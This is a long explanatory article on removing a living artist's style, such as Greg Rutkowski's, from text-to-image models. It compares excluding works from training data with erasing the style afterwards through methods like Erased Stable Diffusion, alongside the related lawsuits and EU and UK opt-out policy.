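# Removing a living artist's style from text-to-image models: leaving the work out of training or erasing the style afterwards

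## How an image model learns an artist's style, and what removing it can mean

A text-to-image model is a program that produces a picture from a written description, called a prompt. The best-known openly released family of these models is Stable Diffusion, which Stability AI launched in August 2022. Developers train text-to-image models on very large collections of captioned pictures, mostly gathered from the web. These collections include the work of practising artists, often with the artist's name in the caption, so a user who adds "in the style of" and a name to a prompt can get a new picture that resembles that artist's work. A developer who wants to stop this has two main options, data exclusion and concept erasure. Data exclusion means leaving the artist's works out of the data before training. Concept erasure means changing the weights of a finished model (the numbers that training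 has set) so that it stops producing the style.

Demands to leave work out of training or erase a style usually start when an artist tries their own name as a prompt and finds that it works. Greg Rutkowski, a Polish digital artist who paints fantasy landscapes and has illustrated for Dungeons & Dragons, became the standard example within weeks of Stable Diffusion's launch. According to MIT Technology Review's *This artist is dominating AI-generated art. And he's not happy about it* (2022), his name had by then been used as a prompt about 93,000 times on Lexica, a site that tracked over 10 million Stable Diffusion images. Michelangelo, Picasso and Leonardo da Vinci had each been used about 2,000 times or fewer. In *Guy Puts Artist Back Into AI System*, Harrison Dupré recounts that after Rutkowski and other artists asked Stability AI to remove their work, someone built an image generator specifically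 for his style. Prompts naming artists are also common on Midjourney, a commercial image generator. In *Identifying Prompted Artist Names from Generated Images* (2025), Su, Shechtman and colleagues found that 14.7% of a random sample of 10,000 Midjourney prompts named one artist and 10.8% named several.

What a developer can do about such a request depends on how the model gets from a name to a look.

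### From noise to picture

Stable Diffusion is a latent diffusion model. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) introduced this design in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* to reduce the computation needed to work on full-size images. It has three parts. An autoencoder compresses a picture into a much smaller array of numbers, called a latent, and turns latents back into pictures. A denoising network generates new latents. A text encoder converts the caption or prompt into numbers for the denoising network.

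Training works on one captioned picture after another. The autoencoder compresses the picture to a latent z. The training program picks a time step t at random and adds random noise ε to the latent, more of it for a larger t, which gives a noisy latent zₜ. The denoising network receives zₜ, the time step and the encoded caption c, and returns an estimate ε̂ of the noise. The loss is the average squared error of that estimate:

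loss = E ‖ε − ε̂(zₜ, t, c)‖²

Here E is the average over pictures, captions, time steps and draws of noise. Training gradually adjusts the weights to reduce this average. To generate a picture, the program starts from pure noise, has the network predict the noise, and removes some of it. It repeats this for a few dozen steps, and then the autoencoder turns the cleaned latent into an image.

The caption enters through cross-attention, a type of layer that recurs throughout the denoising network. The text encoder first turns the caption into a row of vectors, roughly one for each word or fragment of a word. Each location in the half-formed picture then produces a vector known as its query, while each piece of text supplies a key and a value. The better a query matches a key, the more weight that piece of text receives, and the location takes in a mixture of the values according to those weights.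 In symbols:

attention = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V

Q, K and V collect the queries, keys and values, d is the length of the key vectors, and softmax turns the match scores into positive weights that add up to one. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) calls the cross-attention weights a gateway to the prompt. It compares two similar pictures of a car, only one of which came from a prompt containing the word "car". Cross-attention contributed to the car only when the prompt contained the word, while self-attention, which relates the parts of the picture to one another, contributed in both cases. If the same is true of styles, the weights that connect an artist's name to a style are partly separate from the weights that can draw it, and a developer could change the connection without much effect on the ability to draw the style.

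One more mechanism matters, because it strengthens whatever the prompt contributes. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, dropped the label at random from some training examples, so that a single network learned to predict the noise both with and without it. For text prompts, "without" simply means an empty caption. At every step of generation the program makes both predictions and combines them:

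guided = uncond + α(cond − uncond)

With α = 0 the prompt has no influence, and with α = 1 the result is the ordinary prompted prediction. Stable Diffusion uses values above 1, which push the picture further toward the prompt than the network's own prediction would. (Ho and Salimans write the rule as (1 + w)cond − w·uncond, where α = 1 + w.) Stronger guidance makes the pictures less varied. The bracket contains everything that the prompt changes in the prediction, including the effect of an artist's name, so multiplying it can make a fairly weak association from training show strongly in the picture. The erasure method Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD) is based on reversing the sign of this difference to move away from the artist.

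### How a name becomes tied to a look

The training loss measures how well the network predicts noise and has no term for style. A caption helps with that prediction whenever it carries information about the picture. If the noisy latent comes from a Rutkowski painting and the caption includes his name, a network that has learned what his paintings tend to have in common can predict the noise better than one that has not, and training adjusts the weights accordingly. *Style* in this setting means little more than these shared features. *Rethinking Artistic Copyright Infringements in the Era of Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2024) defines it as a set of elements that occur together frequently across an artist's works.

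The captions are mostly alt text, the descriptions that websites attach to images for people who use screen readers. *Glaze* (Shan, Cryan and colleagues, 2023) describes the main public collection, LAION, as 5 billion images from 3 billion webpages with minimal curation. It attributes the success of prompts with Rutkowski's name to the many works labelled with his name in such datasets. Rutkowski had added English alt text to his uploads, which gave the training data unusually clean labels.

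How much an artist's name changes a picture depends on the rest of the prompt. Su and colleagues generated pictures with and without an artist's name, keeping the rest of the prompt and the random seed the same, and measured how similar the pictures were. For SDXL, a later Stable Diffusion model, and a set of 110 frequently prompted artists, the average similarity was 0.571 for short prompts and 0.738 for long ones, so the name changed the picture less when the prompt had many other words.

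The captions from which a model learns to link an artist's name to a look are often wrong or incomplete. In *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?*, Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2024) checked LAION images whose captions mentioned a given person or artist and found that on average only about 60% showed that person or style. Captions that omit an artist's full name are a bigger problem for anyone trying to remove the artist. In the paper's count, the painter Gustav Adolf Mossa has 19 images under his full name and 15,850 under "Mossa" alone, so a filter that searched for the full name would miss nearly all of them.

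Copies and imitations add to the problem. Many of the pictures in Stable Diffusion's training data came from third-party sites such as Pinterest and Fine Art America, so an artist's own website may be the smallest source. MIT Technology Review reported that when Rutkowski searched for his own name in 2022, the results included work that carried his name but was not his. Creative Bloq described a picture circulating on Twitter, of a blurry dragon rider with eight fingers, that he had not painted. A developer who later scrapes the web may collect imitations with the artist's name attached, and these can teach a model something of the style even if every original is missing. Painters also share many elements of their style with their teachers, their followers and others in their genre. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) points out that derivative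 or merely similar works in the data can influence an output as the original would.

Part of the link between an artist's name and style may be in the text encoder rather than the denoising network. Early Stable Diffusion models used an encoder that OpenAI had trained separately on undisclosed data. Stable Diffusion 2.0 replaced that encoder in November 2022, and users soon noticed that "in the style of Greg Rutkowski" no longer gave the result they expected. Many assumed that Stability AI had removed his pictures from the training data. The Decoder reported that the company's founder, Emad Mostaque, denied that it had removed artists' works or blocked their names. He attributed the change to the new encoder, whose training data he said contained far fewer artists and celebrities.

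### What "removal" can mean

In the Stable Diffusion 2.0 episode, the artist's name had stopped working in prompts, but the works were still in the training data. People can easily confuse losing the name with removing the works. "Remove my style" can mean either one, or something more demanding than both.

Removing a style can mean that *the developer did not use the works*. Many artists care about this for its own sake. Shan and colleagues surveyed 1,207 people, nearly all of them professional artists, and found that a major concern was the scraping of art without permission or payment, more than the existence of AI art. Only training without the works fully satisfies this demand, but it does not determine what the model will draw. Bogen and colleagues give the example of CommonCanvas, an image model whose training pictures all have Creative Commons licences. The data contain no unlicensed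 copyrighted images of Mickey Mouse, but they include personal photographs from places like Disney World, and the model can produce a recognisable Mickey Mouse from the prompt "Mickey Mouse".

Removing a style can also mean that *the name has no effect*, so a prompt with the artist's name gives pictures that do not resemble the artist's work. Users would notice this first, and it is the easiest of the demands to test. But the model may still produce the style from a prompt that doesn't name the artist. When Su and colleagues tried the more recent open models Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Flux, artists' names often changed little or nothing, even in simple prompts. They suspected that the training data had been filtered, and thought the models might still reproduce a style if the user described it in words. Some services refuse prompts that name living artists, which filters the input but leaves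 the model unchanged.

The strictest reading is that *nobody can produce the style with the model by any route*, whether through a name, nickname, description, example picture or further training. Fine-tuning, which means continuing to train a finished model on a small set of new pictures, makes this very hard to promise. Shan and colleagues report that as few as 20 works by an artist are enough to teach a general model that artist's style, and that this took 18.3 minutes on average on an inexpensive consumer graphics card. If anyone can download a model's weights, "by any route" has to exclude fine-tuning on the artist's pictures, because otherwise no developer could meet the standard.

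Even without retraining, a failed prompt is weak evidence that the style is gone from the weights. Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) note in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* that a diffusion model turns even a random string of letters into a coherent picture. A model that responds to an erased name with a coherent picture of something else may therefore still retain the style. Lu and colleagues distinguish two ways an erasure method might work. It may steer generation away from the concept but leave the underlying knowledge in place, so that other inputs can still bring the concept back. Or it may suppress the concept itself, which should resist such attempts better but may damage neighbouring concepts more. For an artist's style, steering would be enough to disable the name but would probably fail the "any route" test.

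### The comparison model and the measures

Researchers who study machine unlearning, the removal of particular training data from a model, judge success by comparison with a retain-only model, which is trained from scratch on all the original data except the part to be forgotten. The altered model must behave like the retain-only model for every input (Cho, Hwang and colleagues, 2025, *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*). For an artist, the retain-only model is one that was never trained on the artist's work.

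Such a model still draws something when prompted with the missing name. When Cho and colleagues prompted retain-only models for Van Gogh's style, they got a consistent but wrong style, with a lot of brown and blue and wavy patterns in the background. The style stayed much the same when they repeated the training with different random seeds.

Full retraining is expensive, so experimenters often use a smaller substitute. *TILDE* (2026) takes the finished Stable Diffusion 1.5 and fine-tunes it on UnlearnCanvas, a benchmark of pictures in 50 artistic styles, with one style left out. This gives a clean comparison for the fine-tuning stage, but the starting model had already been trained on LAION. Verma and colleagues put the number of Van Gogh images in Stable Diffusion's training data at about 213,000. For a famous painter, then, leaving out the style excludes only the benchmark pictures, not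 the images used in the original training.

A more basic problem with using the retain-only model to judge erasure is that it satisfies the demand that the works go unused but can still produce something close to the missing style, as CommonCanvas does with Mickey Mouse. An erasure method that prevented this would do what the artist wanted but move further from the standard. Gandikota and colleagues chose a goal other than unlearning for a related reason. A model may have learned a style from a large and unknown part of its data, so there may be no definite list of pictures whose removal an erasure method could imitate.

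Several measures recur in the experiments. The CLIP score uses CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, to rate how well a picture fits a description such as the artist's name. FID measures the distance between two sets of images, often those from the altered model and those from the original. It is a rough measure of quality, and lower values are better. Unlearning accuracy is the share of pictures prompted with the removed style that a classifier does not recognise as that style. Retain accuracy is the share of pictures prompted with other styles that the classifier still recognises correctly. FADE, a measure from Cho and colleagues, directly compares the altered model with a retain-only model. In human ratings, people judge the resemblance. Participants in Gandikota and colleagues' study saw five real works by an artist next to one other image and scored its similarity to them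 from 1 to 5.

CLIP scores and FID need the most caution when studying one particular artist. Verma and colleagues warn that the general-purpose image encoders used in both work well on common objects but cannot reliably tell two artists' styles apart, and for their own measurements they used an encoder trained on artistic style.

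## The case for leaving the artist's work out of training

Artists who ask developers to leave their work out of training object first of all that a company copied their pictures to build a product without asking or paying them. If that is the wrong, nothing the company later does to the finished model can put it right. After a developer erases an artist's name, the model may still use what it learned from the artist's pictures, perhaps how to light a cliff face or pose a rider, because that knowledge has little to do with the name. On this view, only a developer who never trained on the pictures has respected the artist's refusal.

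Rutkowski is now one of eight artists making this complaint in *Andersen v. Stability AI*, a proposed class action in California against Stability AI, Midjourney, DeviantArt and Runway. In the *Joint Case Management Statement* (2026), which both sides filed in January, the artists allege that the companies trained models "without authorization" on their works and those of a class of millions of people. According to Knowing Machines' *Andersen v. Stability AI*, the original complaint linked this use without consent to pictures generated "in the style" of the artists.

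The consent argument, however, is about the use of an artist's pictures, not imitation of them. It applies even if putting the artist's name in a prompt has never reproduced the style, because the company still used the pictures. It doesn't apply if a model that wasn't trained on the pictures happens to produce something close to them. An artist who would still object in that case is worried about imitation or lost commissions, and leaving the work out of training may not help with either.

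Artists also cannot refuse a use they don't know about. In *Protect creators' rights*, a petition to the UK Parliament with more than 10,000 signatures, Phelan asks for a law requiring developers to disclose the copyrighted works they train on, in enough detail for creators to find their own. The government replied in August 2026 that it would look at best practice on transparency as part of a wider review.

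### The law protects works, not styles

Copyright protects particular works, such as a painting or a photograph, but not an artist's style. The US Copyright Office accepts this in its report on AI training. But according to Mondaq's *Copyright Office Stakes Out Position on Use of Works for AI Training*, the Office also thinks that generating works in a similar style to the training data can harm the market for the originals. Market harm is a factor in fair use, the US doctrine that permits some copying without permission. Imitating a style could therefore still count against a developer who copied the works, though the Office's view does not bind the courts.

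Developers have begun to use the distinction in their defence. EVOX Productions, which licenses car photographs, is suing Stability AI and others over about 104,000 pictures. PayAuthors' *Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt move to dismiss EVOX's car-photo suit* (2026) reports Stability AI's argument that EVOX wants to protect a photographic "look" made up of white backgrounds, camera height and lighting. Stability AI also argues that the claim over training comes too late, because Stable Diffusion and its training data were public by October 2022, more than three years before EVOX sued. If the court agrees about the timing, artists who have waited to see how *Andersen* turns out may also be too late to sue over training. The hearing is due in January 2027.

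*Andersen* will not resolve much soon. Judge William Orrick has moved the hearing on class certification and summary judgment to 29 September 2027 and has set no trial date, according to PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026). The copyright claims go forward against all four companies. The artists also bring claims against Midjourney alone under the Lanham Act, the US trademark statute, and these come closest to a claim over style itself. They say that Midjourney, by generating images in their distinctive styles, misappropriated their trade dress, the overall look by which buyers recognise where a product comes from.

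The photo agency Getty Images has sued Stability AI in the United States and the UK over the use of its pictures. The US case concerns more than 12 million photographs, and a judge let most of it proceed in April 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Getty's AI Copyright Suit Survives Stability's Bid for Dismissal* (2026). In the UK, Getty dropped its claim over training at the end of the trial. Mondaq's *Getty Images vs. Stability AI* explains that Stability AI did not deny copying the pictures, but said the copying took place outside the UK. Stability AI's limited records made it hard for Getty to show otherwise. Getty also dropped a claim over the model's outputs, and says it did so because Stability AI agreed to block the prompts in question.

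Film studios are also suing Midjourney. *Midjourney Fights Uphill To Trim Studios' AI Infringement Suit* (Clough, 2026) reports that on 23 November 2026 the judge was inclined to let Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. argue that Midjourney encouraged its users to generate infringing images.

### Opt-outs in late 2026

Article 4 of the European Union's 2019 copyright directive permits text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections, on any work that the miner can lawfully access, unless the rightsholder has reserved that use. For works on the open web, the reservation should be machine-readable. The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to identify and respect these reservations. On 3 November 2026 an Advocate General of the EU's top court gave a non-binding opinion in *Like Company v Google*, a case about chatbots. According to Hannes Snellman's *AI And Copyright*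 (2026), the Advocate General thought that Article 4 would in principle cover the training of language models, but that the court should not decide the point in this case.

Nobody has settled which signals a developer must obey. Companies that sign the EU's voluntary Code of Practice promise to follow robots.txt, a file in which a website's owner lists the pages that automated crawlers should not visit. Several other protocols compete, each with its own vocabulary, according to Wolters Kluwer's *LAION Round 2*. The European Commission wants a list of generally agreed ones. Participants disagreed at the first workshop in June 2026 and the Commission postponed the second, according to *Copyright & AI* (2026), an article from the technology-industry Disruptive Competition Project. The outcome was still pending in late October, according to Slaughter and May's *EU Consults On Copyright Landscape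 In The Age Of Generative AI* (2026).

The Commission has also raised the idea of a central opt-out registry. Agenda Digitale's *Un registro europeo delle opere per proteggerle dall'intelligenza artificiale* describes the study behind it. Researchers interviewed 58 stakeholders and proposed one authoritative central layer, with registration spread over many connected bodies. A registry would give developers a single place to check for opt-outs, but they would still have to honour them, and their record with existing opt-outs is poor. According to Mondaq's *EU Committee On Legal Affairs Issues Report On Generative AI And Copyright*, in February 2026 the European Parliament's legal affairs committee acknowledged evidence that developers had not complied with existing opt-outs. Creative Commons likewise complains in *Key Issues* (2026) that developers do not respect robots.txt.

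The UK government proposed an opt-out system in late 2024 and then retreated from it. More than 10,000 people and organisations responded to its consultation, and Computer Weekly's *UK government puts brakes on opt-out copyright exemption for AI* puts support for the proposal at 3%. In March 2026 ministers said they no longer had a preferred option. The government had still not set out what regulatory action it intended to take when the House of Commons Culture, Media and Sport Committee wrote to the creative industries minister on 13 October to ask which minister and department were now in charge (*AI and copyright*, 2026). The hostility to opt-outs follows from the consent argument, because an opt-out system treats silence as permission, even from an artist who has never heard of robots.txt.

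### How a developer would leave one artist out

A developer who accepts the argument and wants to train a new model without one living painter's work has to find every copy of that work in a collection of perhaps billions of pictures. The developer can search by web address, metadata, caption or the picture itself, but each method misses some copies.

The easiest way to find a painter's work is by web address. The developer lists the painter's own site and portfolio pages and drops every picture from them. This misses reposts on other sites, which can easily outnumber the originals. An artist who relies on robots.txt has the same problem, because only a site's owner can edit that file. The Commission's study also found that such signals lack granularity, so they work poorly on a site that hosts many artists with different wishes.

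An artist can record authorship and a refusal of data mining in a picture's metadata, which sits inside the file and can move with it from site to site. But websites often strip metadata when someone uploads a picture, and a screenshot doesn't copy it. The Commission's researchers found that metadata often disappears or goes unread, and they proposed a registry partly for that reason. *Copyright & AI*, which opposes mandatory metadata opt-outs, also says that metadata is routinely stripped, can be altered and doesn't reliably show who owns a work.

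The developer can then search the captions for the painter's name. The search has to include surnames alone, misspellings, online handles and the titles of well-known works, since a search for the full name can miss nearly everything, as it would for Mossa. Even this broader search misses every copy posted without credit. Some developers also replace web captions with machine-written ones, which describe what is in the picture and may leave out who made it. A search for the name then finds little, but the model is also less likely to connect the name with the style.

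What remains is a search by the pictures themselves. An image encoder turns each picture into a vector, and the developer compares the vectors a and b of two pictures by the angle between them:

similarity = a·b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Exact copies have a similarity score of 1. Resized or recompressed copies should score nearly as high, so the developer can use a set of known works to find many uncredited reposts. A tight crop or a photograph of the painting on a gallery wall scores lower because much of the picture is different. To catch these, the developer has to lower the threshold, which starts to remove other people's pictures too.

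Ren, Materzyńska and colleagues (2024) faced this trade-off in *Opt-In Art* when they tried to remove art in general from a collection of photographs, so that they could train a model called Blank Canvas Diffusion on almost no art. They first dropped pictures whose captions contained art-related words, then dropped pictures that the encoder CLIP scored as close to art-related terms, and set the thresholds by looking at examples. They found art in 315 of 10,000 hand-checked pictures before filtering, and in about 70 of 10,000 afterwards. Paintings fell from 36 to none, but sculptures only from 120 to 29. The two filters removed roughly a fifth of the collection, although only about 3% of the pictures had contained art, so most of the discarded pictures had no art in them.

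Filtering out one painter's work is harder. Ren and colleagues estimate that about a third of the pictures used to train Stable Diffusion 1.4, more than 191 million, contain artwork. The developer must separate the painter's work from all the rest, including work by the painter's teachers and followers, and general-purpose encoders cannot reliably tell two artists' styles apart. An encoder trained on artistic style would help, but the better it recognises the painter's style, the more of other people's work it will flag.

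Other people's pictures in Rutkowski's style also raise a problem of principle. A student who paints dragons in his manner owns the result and may be happy for a developer to train on it. The consent argument gives Rutkowski no veto over that picture, even though a model can learn part of his style from it. The same is true of pictures that earlier models made from prompts with his name. A developer who keeps all these pictures has honoured Rutkowski's refusal, but the model may still respond to his name. Removing them protects his style better but also excludes the work of people who never objected.

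### The text encoder as a way back in

Filtering the training pictures is not enough if the developer takes part of the model from elsewhere. Starting from an existing model's weights would bring in whatever that model had learned. A ready-made text encoder is a less obvious risk.

Many image models take their text encoder from CLIP, which was trained to give a picture and its caption similar vectors. If CLIP's training data included a painter's work, the vector for the painter's name will reflect what the pictures look like. It may lie close to the vectors for phrases such as "epic fantasy landscape" or "golden light through mist". A denoising network trained without the painter's work will still have learned to draw other pictures whose captions produce similar vectors. When a user types the painter's name, the network can therefore draw from it much as it would from a short visual description.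 How closely the result matches the real style will depend on how much of that style other artists share.

Ren and colleagues avoided CLIP for this reason. They used BERT, an encoder trained only on text, and trained both the autoencoder and the denoising network from scratch. They point out that BERT may have picked up information about art from text, but it was never trained to connect words to images. This was enough because they had removed nearly all paintings from the training data. A developer who leaves out only one painter is less well protected, because a text-only encoder can still learn to associate the painter's name with "fantasy illustration", and the training data will still include many fantasy illustrations by other people.

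### What happened with Stable Diffusion 2.0

The evidence suggests that Stable Diffusion 2.0 did not exclude artists' work from training, although many users believed it did. Stability AI changed the data filter and the text encoder in that release. Gandikota and colleagues, citing the company's release notes, say the filter was meant to remove explicit images. They also mention users' reports that "other subjects" had gone, but describe no filter for artists. Mostaque, the company's founder, denied that it had removed artists' works. He had an interest in denying this, and his denial reached the public through news coverage, but it is consistent with everything known about the release.

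Checking such a denial against the company's own files would take a lot of work. In *Andersen*, the artists say that Stability AI handed over about 100 terabytes of training data in more than 260,000 stored objects, with no manifest showing which files belonged to which model. Stability AI answers that this is how it keeps the data and that it has met its obligations. A developer who promises to leave an artist's work out of training needs better records than these to prove that it has done so.

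The release did allow one comparison between filtering and erasure, on nudity. Gandikota and colleagues gave several models the same 4,703 benchmark prompts, which tend to produce inappropriate images, and ran a nudity detector on the results. Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced 796 images with exposed body parts. Version 2.0, trained on the filtered data, produced 417, about 48% fewer. After erasure with the team's own method, ESD, version 1.4 produced 134, about 83% fewer than the original.

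These numbers are weak evidence against exclusion because they are confounded. The erased model is version 1.4 with altered weights, so comparing it with the original is fair. Version 2.0 is a different model with a different text encoder, which may encode the same prompt differently, so the comparison can't show how much of the fall to 417 came from the filter. The filter also targeted explicit images, while the detector counted exposed body parts, which can appear in pictures that such a filter lets through. Gandikota and colleagues say that the high cost of retraining makes it hard to attribute changes in a model's abilities to changes in its training data. Nudity is also a poor stand-in for a painter's style because it appears all over the web under every kind of caption, whereas one painter's work is a limited set of pictures, many of them with a name attached. The test does show that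 a model trained on filtered data can still produce what its developers tried to filter out.

### Models built on permission

A developer can also collect only pictures that come with permission, which removes the need to search for anyone's work. CommonCanvas was trained this way on about 30 million images with Creative Commons licences, compared with some 600 million for Stable Diffusion 1.4. When Ren and colleagues tested both on COCO, a standard set of captioned photographs, CommonCanvas had a better (lower) FID, 8.23 against 12.54, and the same CLIP score. This supports the consent argument, because developers could otherwise reply that nobody can build a decent model without taking everything.

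But a licence covers only the rights the licensor holds, which is how images of Mickey Mouse ended up in the CommonCanvas data. An admirer's painting in Rutkowski's style could also enter the collection under a valid licence. Ren and colleagues note that the data still include art.

Another doubt is what counts as permission. Adobe launched its image generator, Firefly, in March 2023 and marketed it as respectful of creators' rights. Gerald Carter, founder of the stock-photo archive Diversity Photos, gives a less flattering account in PetaPixel's *He Tried to Stop Adobe From Training its AI*. The archive had supplied pictures to Adobe Stock since 2018 under a revenue-sharing contract. In June 2023 Carter asked Adobe to exclude them from Firefly's training data and to negotiate a separate licence. Adobe replied in October that the contract already allowed training, since it let Adobe use the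 pictures to develop "new features and services". Carter refused Adobe's offer of $1,173.93 for nearly 12,000 images, or about ten cents each.

Carter took the dispute to arbitration in 2024. The arbitrator found for Adobe on every claim except negligence, which Carter withdrew because he could not afford the $24,000 for the next step. That claim concerned a leak of the kind described above. Carter said Adobe had put the archive online without watermarks or copyright information, which allowed other AI companies to train on it too. Adobe has since asked a court to confirm the award, and Carter wants the court to set it aside.

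This is Carter's account, but he and Adobe seem to agree that Adobe trained on the pictures under a 2018 contract. Products like Firefly did not exist then, and Carter says nobody offered him a way to opt out. Adobe reads the contract as permission, but it is hard to see when Carter consented by the standard that the artists in *Andersen* apply. A developer who wants to rely on consent needs contracts that mention training, and contributors must have been able to refuse it without giving up the rest of the deal.

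### The models that already exist

Carter's request came three months after Firefly's launch, and the most common objection to exclusion is that such requests come too late. An artist usually learns about a model by using it, after training is over, so an opt-out can affect only the next model. Private opt-out schemes such as Spawning's, which Ren and colleagues list among the existing remedies, have the same limit, as would an EU registry. Even the next model will exclude the work only if the developer checks for opt-outs again, because companies keep the data they have collected, and a later change to an artist's robots.txt file does not affect stored copies. Runway, for example, produced more than 60 terabytes of LAION data from its own holdings for the *Andersen* case.

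Supporters of exclusion can accept most of this and still hold their position. Developers replace their models quickly (Stable Diffusion went from its first public release to version 2.0 in about three months), so a rule that applies to new models soon covers the ones most people use. The objection is also stronger against opt-outs than against exclusion itself, because artists would not need to discover the use first if developers had to ask before training. A court can also address past training, which a registry cannot do. The artists in *Andersen* want the judge to decide whether to issue an injunction against the companies' conduct and how broad it should be.

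Neither an opt-out nor an injunction against Stability AI will remove the influence of Rutkowski's paintings from the copies of Stable Diffusion 1.4 already downloaded to private computers around the world. A company that still runs a model on its own servers can withdraw it, retrain it without the artist's work, or alter its weights.

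## The case for erasing afterwards: steering the model away from the artist's name

Altering the weights lets a company keep its model in service without anyone having to find the artist's pictures first. The first argument for doing so is that artists' requests can come after a model has been trained. In late 2022 Stability AI agreed to let artists opt out of training, but only for the next version of its model (MIT Technology Review, *Artists can now opt out of the next version of Stable Diffusion*, 2022). Artists could look up their works on a website run by the organisation Spawning and mark the ones they wanted left out. By the deadline of 3 March 2023, Spawning had collected opt-outs for about 80 million works (The Decoder, *Artists remove 80 million images from Stable Diffusion 3 training data*). These works were in LAION-5B, a collection Stability AI had already used (Open Future,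 *Spawning.ai announces to have collected opt-out requests for 80 million artworks*, 2023). The opt-outs did not change the models already trained on it.

Individual artists accounted for very few of these opt-outs. Open Future counted about 40,000 works opted out through the website, and more than 79 million through platforms such as ArtStation and large rightsholders such as Shutterstock. The newsletter AI as Normal Technology points out that an illustrator acting alone had to opt out each picture separately.

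A request for erasure can be much shorter, because the developer needs only the artist's name. This matters most when nobody knows which pictures the model learned the style from. *Unstable Unlearning* (Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues, 2024) criticizes existing erasure methods but similarly argues that they are needed, because developers cannot always identify everything unwanted before training and have to remove some of it later.

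Erasure also lets the developer keep pictures by an artist's students and admirers, which exclusion may force the developer to discard.

Erasure is also easier to check than exclusion. An artist can type their name into the altered model and look at the images it produces, but they usually have to trust the developer that their work was left out of training. Bloomberg Law's *Dall-E 3 Is Stoking an Artist Revolt Against AI Scraping* reports that OpenAI would not say how many people had completed the opt-out process for its image models.

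None of this answers the consent argument. Erasure is for artists who want the imitations to stop, so it has to be judged on whether it stops them.

### From a probability to a training target

The best-known erasure method is Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), which Gandikota and colleagues introduced in 2023. Researchers still compare newer methods with it. *HyperErase* (2026), for example, presents it as a success that its effect on the styles of Van Gogh, Leonardo and Picasso is close to ESD's.

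ESD starts from a formula for the model that the developer would like to have. Let P(x) be the probability that the original model generates a picture x, and let c be the artist's name. P(c|x) is the probability that a given picture x belongs with that name, so it is high for pictures that look like the artist's work. The new model should generate such pictures less often:

P_new(x) ∝ P(x) / P(c|x)^η

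The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", and η (eta) sets the strength of the erasure. Suppose the original model is equally likely to generate two pictures, but the first has a 0.9 probability of belonging with the artist's name and the second has a 0.01 probability. With η = 1, the new model should generate the second picture 90 times as often as the first. With η = 2, the ratio is 8,100.

The developer doesn't need a separate classifier to estimate P(c|x), because Bayes' rule expresses it in terms of the image model's own probabilities:

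P(c|x) = P(x|c) P(c) / P(x)

Here P(x|c) is the probability of the picture when the prompt is the artist's name, and P(c) is the overall probability of the name. Putting this into the first formula and taking logarithms gives:

log P_new(x) = log P(x) − η[log P(x|c) + log P(c) − log P(x)] + constant

The next step is to take the gradient, written ∇, which is the direction in which a small change to the picture raises its probability fastest. P(c) and the constant are the same for every picture, so they drop out:

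∇log P_new(x) = ∇log P(x) − η[∇log P(x|c) − ∇log P(x)]

A diffusion model doesn't calculate these probabilities, but its noise predictions provide the gradients. Taking noise out of a latent makes it more probable, so the predicted noise points in the opposite direction to the gradient. A statistical result called Tweedie's formula supplies the scale. Every term has the same sign and scale at a given noise level, so both cancel, and the gradients can be replaced with noise predictions:

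target = uncond − η(cond − uncond)

"Cond" is the prediction with the prompt, and "uncond" is the prediction without it. This is the classifier-free guidance rule with α replaced by a negative number.

The method works only if the difference cond − uncond contains the style. Gandikota and colleagues checked this by eye. They took the difference at the tenth of 50 denoising steps, amplified it tenfold and used the autoencoder's decoder to turn it into a picture. They report seeing patterns typical of the style for both Van Gogh and Picasso. If the model has barely learned to associate an artist's name with a style, the difference will be small and ESD will change little, but such a name wouldn't produce convincing imitations anyway.

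### The training loop

ESD uses two copies of the model, which are identical at the start. One stays frozen throughout and the other is trained. Each training step goes as follows:

1. The trained copy starts from noise and partly generates a picture from a prompt with the artist's name, stopping at a time step t.
2. The frozen copy predicts the noise in this half-finished picture twice, once with the name and once with an empty prompt.
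3. The program combines the two predictions into the target.
4. The trained copy makes its own prediction with the name, and the program adjusts its weights to bring that prediction closer to the target.

Gandikota and colleagues repeated this for 1,000 steps with a batch size of 1, so the erasure used 1,000 half-finished pictures. Because the model made all of them, the developer never handles a real work by the artist.

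Suppose that, for a single number in the latent, the frozen copy predicts 0.20 with an empty prompt and 0.50 with the artist's name. The name adds 0.30. With η = 1, the target is 0.20 − 0.30 = −0.10, so the trained copy is trained to predict −0.10 when given the name.

Guidance then magnifies the change. With a guidance strength of 7.5, the original model's guided prediction is 0.20 + 7.5 × 0.30 = 2.45. If training reaches the target and leaves the empty-prompt prediction at 0.20, the new guided prediction is 0.20 + 7.5 × (−0.30) = −2.05. A name with no effect would give 0.20, so the artist's name now pushes the picture away from the artist's style about as strongly as it used to pull towards it.

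The developer can strengthen the erasure by raising η, but this also makes the model worse at drawing other things. In tests on nudity, erasing with η = 1 removed 83% of cases, and a classifier's accuracy on the model's pictures of ordinary objects fell by 7%. Erasing with η = 10 removed 92% of cases, but accuracy fell by 34%. Gandikota and colleagues used η = 1 for artists' styles.

ESD's target steers the model away from the artist's name without specifying a replacement style, whereas concept ablation substitutes a broader term for the name. Lu and colleagues found that models edited with ESD produced fairly varied pictures when prompted with the erased concept. Methods that suppress a concept more directly often produced one consistent substitute.

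The first formula describes a model that draws the artist's style less often whatever the prompt, but the loop corrects only the prediction made with the artist's name. The loss has no term that penalises the model for drawing the style when the prompt describes it in other words, and no term that protects other artists' styles. The effect on prompts without the name depends on which weights the developer allows to change.

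### Which weights to change

Gandikota and colleagues tried two main versions. ESD-x changes only the cross-attention layers, and ESD-u changes only the other layers of the denoising network.

Cross-attention computes its keys and values from the words of the prompt. ESD-x changes the weights that do this, so it should most affect prompts whose text vectors resemble those of the artist's name. A prompt for a watercolour of a harbour has different vectors, so its keys and values should change much less. ESD-x leaves the layers that draw brushstrokes and colours unchanged. In the researchers' example, it removed Van Gogh's style when the prompt named him and left other artists' styles mostly intact.

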